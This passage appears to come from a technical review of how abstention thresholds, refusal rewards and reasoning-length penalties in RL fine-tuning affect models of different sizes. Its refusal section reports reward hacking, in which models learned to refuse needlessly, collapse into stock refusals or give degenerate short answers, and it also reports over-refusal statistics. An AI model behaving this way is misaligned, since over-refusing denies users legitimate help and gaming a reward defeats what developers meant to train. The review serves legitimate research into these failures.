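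Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker response in a larger model, Qwen3-14B, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* Their prompts stated the answering threshold τ. A right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one lost τ and abstaining earned 0, which is equivalent to an error penalty of τ/(1 − τ) when a right answer earns 1. Using TriviaQA questions, they trained on thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested on 0.65 and 0.85.

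The twelve runs covered four versions of the training, with three random seeds each. Two versions showed each question with a single threshold and differed in the size of the groups used for GRPO-style comparisons, which was four responses in one and eight in the other. A third showed each question with all three thresholds. The fourth used the same prompts as the third, but its reward always applied a threshold of 0.75, whatever threshold the prompt stated.

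Training made the model far more cautious overall, lowering average coverage from 79% to between 28% and 46%, depending on the version. But raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only 2.0 points in the third version and 2.2 points in the fourth. This small response was no larger when the reward depended on the threshold. None of the planned comparisons between versions showed a clear difference in average reward, and the direction of the differences varied by seed.

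One possible reason is that the reward for a right answer is always exactly 1 more than for a wrong one, so changing τ makes no difference in a group where every response gives an answer. Each run also used only 504 questions, so longer training might have worked better.

The model's judgements of its own answers did contain enough information to follow a threshold. Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to estimate whether a proposed answer was right, then had a program withhold answers that scored below the threshold. On 200 questions, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 lowered this system's coverage from 46% to 1%, compared with a drop from 30% to 25% for the third version of the trained model.

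The same team had earlier trained two models from one family, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B, with a stated threshold that also set the reward. The larger model scored higher per question on TriviaQA (0.034 against −0.004) but lower on NQ-Open (−0.037 against −0.004). Terven and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to scale, partly because only the smaller model had supervised training first. The scores also measure how useful the answers were overall, so they do not show which model adjusted more when the threshold changed.

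## Refusal rewards from 2 to 32 billion parameters

When deciding whether to refuse a request, a model has to judge whether answering would do harm, even if it knows the answer. A reward for refusing sets a threshold for that judgement, much as it would for a judgement of whether the answer is right. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, to answer or refuse questions about images. When the reward favoured refusing, the larger models exploited it less, but more than half of the largest model's responses were still worse than before this training.

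### When refusing pays

Each item was an image and a question, and a large language model had labelled it harmless, risky or ambiguous. Yao and colleagues first fine-tuned each Qwen model on 2,439 example responses, most of them ordinary answers to harmless items. They then trained the models using GRPO with an "outcome-only" reward, which depends on the label and on whether the response contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "unable to".

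| Item | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

Each word lowers the reward by a further 0.01, very repetitive text lowers it by 0.3, and a response of more than five words raises it by 0.1. The correctness of an answer doesn't affect the reward.

The model never sees the label. If an item is risky with probability p and otherwise harmless, refusing earns on average

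3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5

and answering earns the same amount with the opposite sign. Refusing is therefore better whenever p is above 1/3, so the best policy refuses some items that are almost twice as likely to be harmless as risky.

The per-word penalty lowers this threshold because refusals are shorter than answers. If answers are 90 words longer, answering loses an extra 0.9 in reward, so refusing is better when 9p − 3 + 0.9 > 0, or when p is above about 0.23.

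In the main training set, 234 of the 649 items (36%, just above 1/3) were risky. A model that could not tell risky items from the rest would earn 0.12 per item by refusing everything and lose 0.12 per item by answering everything, before the length penalty.

### Why a better classifier refuses less

As with abstention, two models can use the same threshold and still behave very differently. Suppose 36 of 100 items are risky, and each model can sort the items into only two piles, suspicious and innocent-looking.

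| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious pile | 50 items, 22 risky (p = 0.44) | 40 items, 34 risky (p = 0.85) |
| Innocent-looking pile | 50 items, 14 risky (p = 0.28) | 60 items, 2 risky (p = 0.03) |
| Harmless items refused, threshold 1/3 | 28 of 64 | 6 of 64 |
| Harmless items refused, threshold 0.23 | 64 of 64 | 6 of 64 |

The stronger classifier over-refuses far less under the same reward. The length term makes the weaker classifier refuse everything but doesn't change the stronger one's behaviour, so the stronger one also looks less sensitive to that term. If larger models are better at recognizing risky items, over-refusal should fall with size even if size has no other effect on how models respond to rewards.

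However, GRPO may not train a model towards the threshold of 1/3. All responses in a group are to the same item, so they share the same label. When they differ only in whether they refuse, the group contains only two different rewards, and group normalization makes refusing a risky item count no more than answering a harmless one. GRPO therefore pushes a model that can't tell risky items from harmless ones towards refusing only if more than half of the items are risky, and 64% of the items in the main training set were harmless.

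When all eight responses in a group answer the question, their rewards differ almost only in the length term, so normalization enlarges that term. The reward could therefore train a model to give very short answers as well as to refuse.

### Hacking rates at four sizes

Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from the same family, to judge whether each trained model's response was reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The judge also received the image, the label and an example of a good response. Generic or irrelevant answers counted as hacking along with needless refusals, so the hacking rate is broader than over-refusal. Correct refusals of risky items did not count.

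The table gives the rates on 320 unambiguous test items. The "answer-aware" reward is also higher when the model uses the same words as the example response.

| Model size | Hacking rate, outcome-only reward | Hacking rate, answer-aware reward | Difference in points (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 17.1 |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 16.6 |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 4.6 |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 6.4 |

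Under the outcome-only reward, almost all of the decline came between 2 and 8 billion parameters. With 320 items, the sampling error is two to three points, which is too large to establish that the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion-parameter model. The smallest model was also at a disadvantage because Yao and colleagues stored its parameters, but not those of the other models, at reduced precision during supervised fine-tuning.

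These hacking rates describe the models after training, so they partly reflect how each model behaved beforehand. Size has a smaller effect when each model is compared with its starting version. The judge also scored each response from 0 to 10 alongside the same model's response from before GRPO. The average score fell by 0.98 points at 2 billion parameters and by 0.64 at 32 billion. The larger model's drop in quality was therefore 35% smaller, while its hacking rate was 57% lower.

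At 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of responses scored lower than the starting model's. Hacking accounted for 18.3% of responses, so at least 36.6% were worse in some other way. Many of these could be very short answers. An answer to a harmless item receives a reward of 1.54 if it has six words and 0.60 if it has a hundred, regardless of content. A larger model may be good at recognizing harmless items and still learn to answer them badly, because the reward doesn't depend on the quality of the answer.

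Yao and colleagues argue that the training created new failures. In several settings, hacking was more common among responses that earned more reward than the starting model's response to the same item. This is evidence that the reward favoured hacking, but the comparison doesn't show whether the starting model's response was also hacking. The drop in average scores is better evidence of harm.

Adding ambiguous items, with 260 in the training set and 182 in a larger test set, raised the hacking rate under the outcome-only reward from 42.6% to 48.1% at 2 billion parameters and from 33.2% to 39.3% at 4 billion. On an ambiguous item, refusing earns 1.5 more than answering no matter what the image contains, although the example response is an answer with a short safety note. In this training set, refusing everything earns 0.73 more per item than answering everything, compared with 0.24 in the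 main training set. Refusing is also the better-rewarded response on 56% of the items, so even with normalization the reward would push a model that can't tell the items apart towards refusing.

### What paying for content changed

The answer-aware reward adds half of a revised refusal score to a keyword score. The refusal score is +2 for refusing a risky item and −2.5 for answering it, −1.5 and +1 for a harmless item, and −0.2 and +0.5 for an ambiguous one. The keyword score is

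3 · √(share of the example response's words that appear in the model's response).

The refusal scores alone would raise the threshold only from 0.33 to 0.36. The keyword score probably had a larger effect. A response containing 36% of the example's words earns 1.8, and one containing 4% earns 0.6. For a harmless item, the example is a helpful answer, so a refusal or a very short answer earns less of this reward.

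The last column of the table above comes closer to measuring reward sensitivity than the hacking rates do, because each row compares the same model under two rewards. Changing the reward lowered the hacking rate by about 17 points in the two smaller models and by 5 or 6 in the two larger ones, but the larger models had less hacking to remove. As a proportion of the rate under the outcome-only reward, the cuts were 40%, 50%, 24% and 35% from the smallest model to the largest, with no steady trend. The two rewards also differ in several terms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any single weight.

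The change in quality showed no steady trend with model size either. Under the answer-aware reward, training raised the average score by 0.21, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.22 points, again from the smallest model to the largest. The share of responses that got worse was 40%, 35%, 42% and 26%. That share was lowest for the largest model but highest for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Yao and colleagues tried a third reward that used a list of keywords for each image. It also rewarded naming things visible in the image and penalized words that matched neither the image nor the example. Hacking rates were 2.2 to 3.4 points higher than under the answer-aware reward at all four sizes, perhaps because a response could earn the extra reward by listing objects. The difference was as large at 32 billion parameters as at 2 billion. On a separate set of questions about charts, they had a model judge whether the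 response drew on the image, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

These results all come from one model family, which Yao and colleagues trained with LoRA instead of adjusting all its parameters. A judge from the same family could also favour some kinds of response over others. The study appears to include only one run at each setting, and the earlier abstention experiments show how much two runs with the same reward can differ.

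### The size trend depends on the algorithm

In a separate stress test, the reward did not depend on the label. It was +5 for the exact phrase "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", +1 for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. Responses of more than 15 words lost 0.5 for every five extra words. A model gets the most reward by giving the same refusal to every question, so a low hacking rate means that it did not learn to do this.

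Yao and colleagues trained the 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on this reward with three algorithms. RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate from 2B to 8B | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | between 48% and 53% | little change |
| RLOO | between 67% and 68% | no change |
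| DAPO | 67.2%, 48.5%, 45.5% | large fall |

With the same models and the same bad reward, an experimenter who used only DAPO would conclude that larger models resist the reward much better, while one who used only RLOO would conclude that size makes no difference. At 2 billion parameters DAPO was about as vulnerable as RLOO, but at 8 billion it had the lowest rate of the three algorithms.

RLOO's hacking rate may be constant across sizes because it has reached its maximum. Correct refusals of risky items do not count as hacking, so a model that refuses everything has a hacking rate roughly equal to the share of harmless items in the test. If about two thirds of the items were harmless, all three RLOO models had collapsed into refusing everything, as had the smallest DAPO model. The test then could not detect differences between sizes under RLOO, because the reward was strong enough to cause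 this collapse at every size.

Yao and colleagues suggest that group normalization protected GRPO by diluting the extreme reward. A small calculation supports this. In a group split evenly between the rewarded phrase and short ordinary answers, the rewards are 5 and −1, with a standard deviation of 3. Dividing by that standard deviation shrinks the gap between them from 6 to 2. GRPO adds the KL penalty outside the normalization, while their version of RLOO included it in the reward. With the same β of 0.04, the penalty is therefore three times as large relative to the gap in GRPO as in RLOO.

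Their explanation for DAPO is less convincing. They credit its "decoupled clipping", which sets separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower a token's probability, and suggest that only larger models have the capacity to benefit from it. But they list only one limit, 0.2, in their settings, so decoupled clipping may not have been active.

Between 2 and 8 billion parameters, GRPO's hacking rate fell by more than half under the outcome-only reward but hardly changed in the stress test. This would be expected if larger models were simply better at recognizing risky items, because that skill increases the outcome-only reward but not the stress-test reward. The stress test also used different training items, many more supervised examples and different LoRA settings, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

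The ranking of algorithms can also change with model size on ordinary tasks. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, scored worst at 3 billion parameters (6.9%, below the untrained model's 10.7%) and best at 7 billion (85.8%). SimPO scored the same at 3 billion parameters with and without LoRA, so LoRA was not the cause. Formatting explains part of the reversal. Grading the untrained 3-billion-parameter model's answers more leniently raised its score from 10.7% to 62.9%, so the strict scores partly measured whether a model wrote its answer in the expected form. Li tested reinforcement learning only on the two smallest models.

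### Refusal training on text

The idea that size eases the conflict between safety and helpfulness is older than these experiments. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that training for harmlessness conflicts with training for helpfulness. Larger preference models, the networks that supply the reward, did better on both and depended much less on the proportions of the two kinds of training data. This result concerns the size of the preference model, not the policy. For policies, the paper reported that small models got worse at many other tasks after training, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better.

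Two years later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that Meta's 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety examples than its 70-billion-parameter models to reach comparable safety. In that sense the larger models were more sensitive to safety training. The examples were part of supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for rewards.

Comparisons of finished models disagree about how over-refusal changes with size. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on harmless prompts that sound dangerous and found no consistent relationship with size. Llama-3.2-1B complied with 78% of the prompts and Llama-3.1-405B with 56%. *aiXamine* (2025), which combined four other test sets, found that the larger model refused less in two families. Qwen2.5-14B refused fewer harmless prompts than Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama-3.2-3B fewer than Llama-3.2-1B. The *FalseReject*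 prompts are harder because each had been refused by at least one model before it was included. Developers may also have given each size different safety training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

A model that refuses more often is not necessarily safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). One of them, Airavata, refused 41% of the harmless requests and still complied with 12% of the harmful ones. The audit suggests that models differ a good deal in how well they tell the two apart, because if they differed only in their threshold for refusing, those that refused more harmless requests would also comply with fewer harmful ones.

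Training models of several sizes the same way is more informative. Zhang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned base models on general instructions, then repeated the process after adding some careful answers to prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. The table shows how often the models fully or partly answered harmless test prompts.

| Model | General instructions only | With the added examples | Rise in points (derived) |
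|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70.1% | 95.6% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5% | 99.2% | 34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.4% | 97.1% | 31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.4% | 98.8% | 41 |

In both families, the larger model refused more than the smaller one at the start and less at the end, so the added examples changed it more. The final scores are so close to 100% that the test may not show differences between the trained models.

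The form of the training responses can matter more than model size. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. They varied whether the response to a harmful request was a stock refusal phrase, a reason for refusing, or both. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models complied with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

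| Model | Phrase only | Phrase and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 47% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57% | 49% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 40% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 52% | 71% |

Changing the response shifted each model's compliance by 25 to 31 points, while changing the size within a family shifted it by at most 17. With stock phrases only, the largest Qwen model complied more than the smaller ones, but the larger Llama model complied less. With reasons only, the larger models did slightly better in both families. Kim and Kim argue that stock phrases teach a model to react to alarming words, whereas reasons draw its attention to the request's purpose.

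In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a clearer advantage for larger models when the training responses included reasoning. They fine-tuned 15 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on examples that reflect on a harmful request before refusing it. Within a family, the larger models then refused fewer harmless prompts. On one test, Llama-2-70B complied with 64% of harmless prompts after ordinary safety training and 96% after training on reflections written by GPT-4. Si and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more from the reflections because they reason better.

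More safety training can also cause a large model to over-refuse when smaller ones do not. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) used DPO, another method that learns from fixed pairs of responses, with growing numbers of safety examples. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed fairly stable in every model except Llama-3.1-70B, where they jumped after about 2,000 examples and passed 20% near 4,000. Llama-3.1-70B was also the safest model in the study. The study comes close to measuring sensitivity at several model sizes, but it varies the amount of data rather than a reward weight.

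Kim and Kim also varied the number of safety examples, but only in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the examples refused with stock phrases, increasing their number from 256 to 2,048 cut Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmless prompts from 46% to 18%. When the examples gave reasons for refusing, compliance stayed at about 65%. The sensitivity of a model this size to the amount of safety training therefore depends on how the examples are worded.

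In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used safety rewards for reinforcement learning on text at 1.5, 7, 14 and 671 billion parameters. A language-model grader scored whether a response to a harmful prompt recognized the danger, contained nothing harmful, reached a conclusion consistent with its reasoning and offered a safe alternative. They chose training prompts of suitable difficulty for each model size and used more of them for larger models, so their results do not isolate the effect of size either. Their over-refusal results, which appear to be for the 7-billion-parameter model, do show how much the rewards for harmless prompts matter.

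| Training | Harmless prompts refused (average of three tests) | Safety score (average of two tests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| Safety rewards on harmful prompts | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| The same, with rewards for answering harmless prompts that look harmful | 22.3% | 96.1% |

In the second row, the training also included mathematics and coding problems, so a model that refused everything would have lost reward. But the training included no harmless prompts that looked dangerous, so a model lost no reward for refusing such prompts. Once the training included them, over-refusal fell by more than half and the safety score dropped by 3 points.

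## Length penalties on reasoning

The refusal rewards in Yao and colleagues' experiments included a penalty of 0.01 per word, which may have taught the models to answer very briefly. Developers of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, deliberately use such penalties because every token takes computing time.

A length penalty with a constant weight can affect a more accurate model more strongly, because group normalization enlarges the penalty whenever all the responses in a group are correct. In four of five published comparisons, a model with 7 billion parameters shortened its reasoning by a larger percentage than one with 1.5 billion. In the one comparison that tried a range of penalty weights at both sizes, the larger model's accuracy fell sharply at a lower weight than the smaller model's did.

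### Four ways to charge for length

In the formulas below, R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of tokens in the response, and w is the reward weight.

| Form of penalty | Reward |
|---|---|
| Cost per token | R − wℓ |
| Relative to the group | R + w(0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min)/(ℓ_max − ℓ_min)) |
| Only on right answers | 1 + w/√ℓ if right, 0 if wrong |
| Budget of B tokens | R if ℓ ≤ B, 0 otherwise |

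In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) penalize each token in a response. The penalty reaches 0.1 at the maximum length of 4,096 tokens, and a correct answer receives a reward of 0.9. A 4,000-token attempt therefore has a higher expected reward than stopping immediately only if its chance of success is above about 11%. A weaker model falls below this threshold on more problems, so the same penalty gives it more incentive to give up.

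*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the group-relative formula from the training of the model Kimi k1.5. The shortest right answer in a group gains 0.5w and the longest loses 0.5w, whether their lengths are 100 and 120 tokens or 5,000 and 10,000. Wrong answers can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen et al., 2025) gives a bonus for brevity only to correct answers, so the model can't earn it by giving up. With w = 4, a correct answer earns a bonus of 0.4 at 100 tokens, 0.2 at 400 and 0.04 at 10,000. The pressure to shorten is therefore strongest on problems the model can already solve briefly.

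*DLER* (2025) describes the simplest form of a length budget, in which any response over the limit earns no reward. The same limit can affect two models differently. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used 4,820 tokens on average and the 7-billion-parameter model used 3,601. A budget of 4,000 tokens would be below the smaller model's average but above the larger one's.

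### Why the same weight can count for more in a better model

Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct and four of them lose 0.02 for being long. The rewards are 1 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.01. After normalization, the short responses have an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. If instead half of each kind are wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and the same penalty lowers a response's advantage by only about 0.04.

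| Right answers in a group of eight | Gap in advantage between a short and a long right answer |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 2 |

The change comes almost entirely when a group goes from one wrong answer to none, so the effect depends mainly on how often a group is entirely right. This happens in 0.4% of groups when the model solves the problem 50% of the time, 6% at 70%, 43% at 90% and 92% at 99%. If entirely right groups always split evenly into short and long responses, the average gap rises from about 0.05 at a success rate of 50% to about 0.9 at 90%, with no change in the weight.

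Lowering the length penalty's weight does not help in groups whose rewards differ only in the length term, because normalization cancels the weight. A penalty weight of 0.002 would have the same effect as one of 0.2.

When every response in a group is correct, training still discourages the long ones about as strongly as it discourages a wrong answer in a group where half the responses are correct. A heavy length penalty can also make training discourage correct responses in groups that contain wrong ones. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which a length penalty changes a correct response's advantage from 1 to −0.17. Tan and colleagues prevent this by replacing any negative advantage of a correct response with a small positive one.

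The effective weight of a length penalty can be high for very weak and very strong models and low for those in between. A per-token penalty also applies to wrong answers, so its effect is enlarged in groups where every answer is wrong, just as it is where every answer is right. This pushes a very weak model strongly toward short wrong answers and a very strong one toward short right ones. Only penalties restricted to right answers avoid this pressure on weak models.

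Some designers deliberately make the length penalty grow with the model's ability. In Tan and colleagues' method, the coefficient on length rises from 0.07 when two of the eight responses in a group are correct to 0.16 when all eight are. Li and colleagues multiply the reward for correctness by a factor that falls with length, so length matters more when that reward is high.

### Evidence for the effect

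Several teams have run into this problem, though none seems to have measured how often models of different sizes produce groups in which every answer is right. Ling and colleagues first tried GRPO but abandoned it because responses shrank very fast and training optimized length at the expense of accuracy. They blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation in groups where every answer is right. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, make the same diagnosis and use DAPO, which discards such groups.

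The most useful numbers come from Li and colleagues, who compared a fixed budget, their own multiplicative penalty, and an earlier penalty that lowers the reward for correct answers that are long relative to their group. AIME 2024 is the harder of their two tests.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a length term | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
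| Budget of 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Group-relative penalty, w = 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Group-relative penalty, w = 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The budget reduced accuracy on the hard test, while the group-relative penalty reduced it on the easy test, where the responses in a group are more often all correct. Increasing the group-relative weight twentyfold shortened responses on MATH500 by only another 6%, which fits the prediction that the weight cancels when every response in a group is correct. But accuracy on MATH500 fell by a further 15 points, so the weight must still have mattered in other groups.

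The multiplicative penalty did better on both tests, although the cancellation still occurs. When every answer in a group is right, rewards differ only by length, and normalization enlarges the differences. Its advantage may come from groups with both right and wrong answers, where a wrong answer earns nothing for being short.

Leaving out the division avoids this enlargement, but a better model still gets a larger share of its training signal from length, because fewer of its groups contain a wrong answer. If a model solves 99% of its training problems, most updates can do little except shorten its responses.

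### The same recipe at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Comparing a penalized model only with its starting version can overstate the penalty's effect, because reinforcement learning often shortens responses even without a length term. Zhang and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens during training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training under this limit without a penalty cut the average response on MATH500 from 5,770 tokens to 1,929. Adding the penalty reduced it further, to 1,105.

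They also trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math with and without the penalty.

| Model | Accuracy without penalty | Tokens without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Tokens with penalty | Change in tokens (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 68.2% | 686 | 71.4% | 496 | −28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.0% | 672 | 71.2% | 405 | −40% |

This comparison comes unusually close to isolating the effect of size. Without the penalty, the two models had nearly the same accuracy and response length, but the penalty shortened the larger model's responses more. However, the larger model could have reached a similar average accuracy by solving more problems every time and others never, which would have given it more groups in which every response was correct. The penalty also shortened the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 43%, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter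 Qwen's, so the type of model mattered at least as much as size.

The smaller Qwen model shortened its responses from 686 to 496 tokens, although this was worth less than 0.005 in reward per response, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. Normalization may explain how such a small incentive could change behaviour so much.

The table below adds four comparisons, all on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One is from *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which uses one reward for short correct answers and another for leaving out unnecessary steps. The figures for Ling and colleagues are from MATH500 with a weight of 4.

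| Study | Compared with | Tokens, 1.5B | Tokens, 7B | Accuracy, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Same training, no penalty | −28% | −40% | +3.2 points | +1.2 points |
| Tan and colleagues | GRPO, no penalty | −30% | −36% | −1.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Ling and colleagues | Starting model | −48% | −54% | −2.6 points | −1.1 points |
| Chang and colleagues | Starting model | −53% | −57% | +16.3% | +11.5% |
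| *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* | Starting model | −52% | −46% | −2.1% | −1.8% |

The larger model shortened its responses more in four of the five comparisons, usually by 4 to 12 percentage points. Where accuracy fell, it fell less in the larger model. The choice of baseline also matters. Tan and colleagues' two models both shortened their responses by 39% relative to their starting versions. The larger model's reduction was greater only relative to ordinary GRPO, which had already shortened the smaller model's responses more than the larger model's.

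Groups in which every answer is right can't be the only reason for this pattern. Ling and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation and Chang and colleagues discarded these groups, but both found that the larger model shortened its responses slightly more. Ling and colleagues suggest a simpler cause, which is that their training problems, taken from GSM8K, were easy enough for the 7-billion-parameter model to drop most of its working and still be right. With a weight of 4, it shortened its GSM8K responses by 87%, compared with 51% for the smaller model.

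### Changing the weight at both sizes

Those comparisons use one weight per method, so they measure each method's overall effect, not reward sensitivity. Ling and colleagues also tried seven weights on each model, with three training runs per weight. The table shows some of the MATH500 results.

| Weight w | 1.5B tokens | 1.5B accuracy | 7B tokens | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5,446 | 82.9% | 4,141 | 92.4% |
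| 1 | 3,558 | 83.2% | 2,015 | 91.2% |
| 4 | 2,811 | 80.3% | 1,906 | 91.3% |
| 5 | 3,350 | 81.9% | 2,009 | 89.0% |
| 8 | not tested | not tested | 1,362 | 88.5% |
| 10 | not tested | not tested | 816 | 78.9% |
| 20 | 2,620 | 77.5% | not tested | not tested |
| 30 | 2,569 | 74.6% | not tested | not tested |

Most of the shortening had already happened at the lowest weight. Some of it probably came from the 2,000-token limit on each response during training, but no run used a weight of 0, which would have shown how much.

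Between weights of 1 and 5, neither model was consistently more sensitive. Raising the weight fivefold shortened the smaller model's responses by 20% on GSM8K, 6% on MATH500 and 13% on AIME 2024, and the larger model's by 32%, almost nothing and 9%, respectively. Response lengths also went up and down between neighbouring weights, so small differences mean little.

At higher weights, the larger model lost more accuracy than the smaller one. Raising the weight from 8 to 10 lowered its accuracy by almost 10 points on MATH500 and 8 on AIME 2024. At a weight of 10, it was 13.5 points below its starting accuracy on MATH500, while the smaller model was only about 5 points below its own at a weight of 20. A developer who tested high weights on the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have been wrong to assume that a larger model would tolerate them at least as well.

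Ling and colleagues judged a weight of 2 best for the smaller model and 4 best for the larger, better model. The larger model also broke down at a lower weight than the smaller one, which leaves less room for error in setting it.

### Why small models often gain accuracy

Training with a length penalty often raises small models' accuracy, even though they need their written reasoning more than large models do and so might be expected to suffer most. This is partly because much of their text is useless. Zhang and colleagues found that repetition accounted for over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long examples. One response contained the word "wait" 577 times and never reached an answer. Smaller models repeated themselves more than larger ones.

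Wrong answers also tend to be longer than right ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports this for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, and Zhang and colleagues report it for three other models. In a group that contains both right and wrong answers, a length penalty therefore often pushes in the same direction as the reward for correctness.

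Shorter responses are also more likely to finish within the token limit. When Chang and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 8,192 tokens per problem, it ran out in 351 of 480 attempts on AIME 2024. On average across four tests, 23% of its unfinished attempts already contained the right answer. A model that stops repeating itself can finish such attempts correctly without getting better at mathematics. Changes in accuracy are therefore a poor guide to how much useful reasoning a penalty has removed, especially in small models.

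### Beyond 7 billion parameters

Few researchers have tested length penalties on several larger model sizes. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) lists about forty training studies, most of which use models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The exceptions include ARM, with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion, and DAST, with models of 7 and 32 billion. DAST learns from pairs of responses ranked partly by length, rather than from reinforcement learning with a length penalty. It is therefore an open question whether larger models continue to shorten their reasoning more.

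*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which covers a wider range of model sizes, suggests that the training method matters more than size. It tested a method called TokenProbe on several models, including Qwen models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Responses became 1.8 to 4.2 times shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, TokenProbe made responses 2.9 times shorter, while two earlier methods made them 1.3 to 1.4 times shorter at similar accuracy. This difference between methods is larger than any difference between sizes in the comparisons at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

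### One model at two stages of training

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, separated the effect of ability from that of size by applying the same length penalty to one small network at different points in its pretraining. The network had to multiply 15 numbers, each +1 or −1. In the pretraining data, 10% of examples showed the running product after every number, 10% skipped about half of these steps, and 80% gave only the answer.

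The network learned the full working early and the shorter working much later. It never learned to produce the answer directly, so a one-token response was a guess with a 50% chance of being right. In reinforcement learning, a right answer received a reward of 1, and every response lost 0.4 times its length divided by 15. The table shows the average reward for each kind of response, not counting the token that ends it.

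| Response | Length | Early checkpoint (derived) | Late checkpoint (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working | 15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shorter working | 8 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Guess | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Reinforcement learning with the length penalty produced an accurate and brief model when it started from the late checkpoint (50,000 pretraining steps), but failed when it started from the early one (5,000 steps). Training without the penalty succeeded from both checkpoints.

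The number of parameters was the same, so ability alone decided whether the penalty worked. Tsilivis and colleagues say the penalty failed early on because the network could not yet use the shorter working. This explanation may be incomplete, since full working still earned more reward than guessing at the early checkpoint. However, the penalty cut that lead from 0.5 to 0.13, and most of the network's samples were guesses. As with error penalties, training can fail to find the behaviour that earns the most reward.

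The algorithm, REINFORCE, does not divide by the standard deviation, so normalization did not affect the result. This is a toy problem, but it suggests that a length penalty that suits a capable model can ruin a weaker one. Normalization creates the opposite risk because it strengthens the penalty as a model improves. Which risk is greater probably depends on whether the model already has a shorter way to get the right answer.

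### Length rewards and abstention

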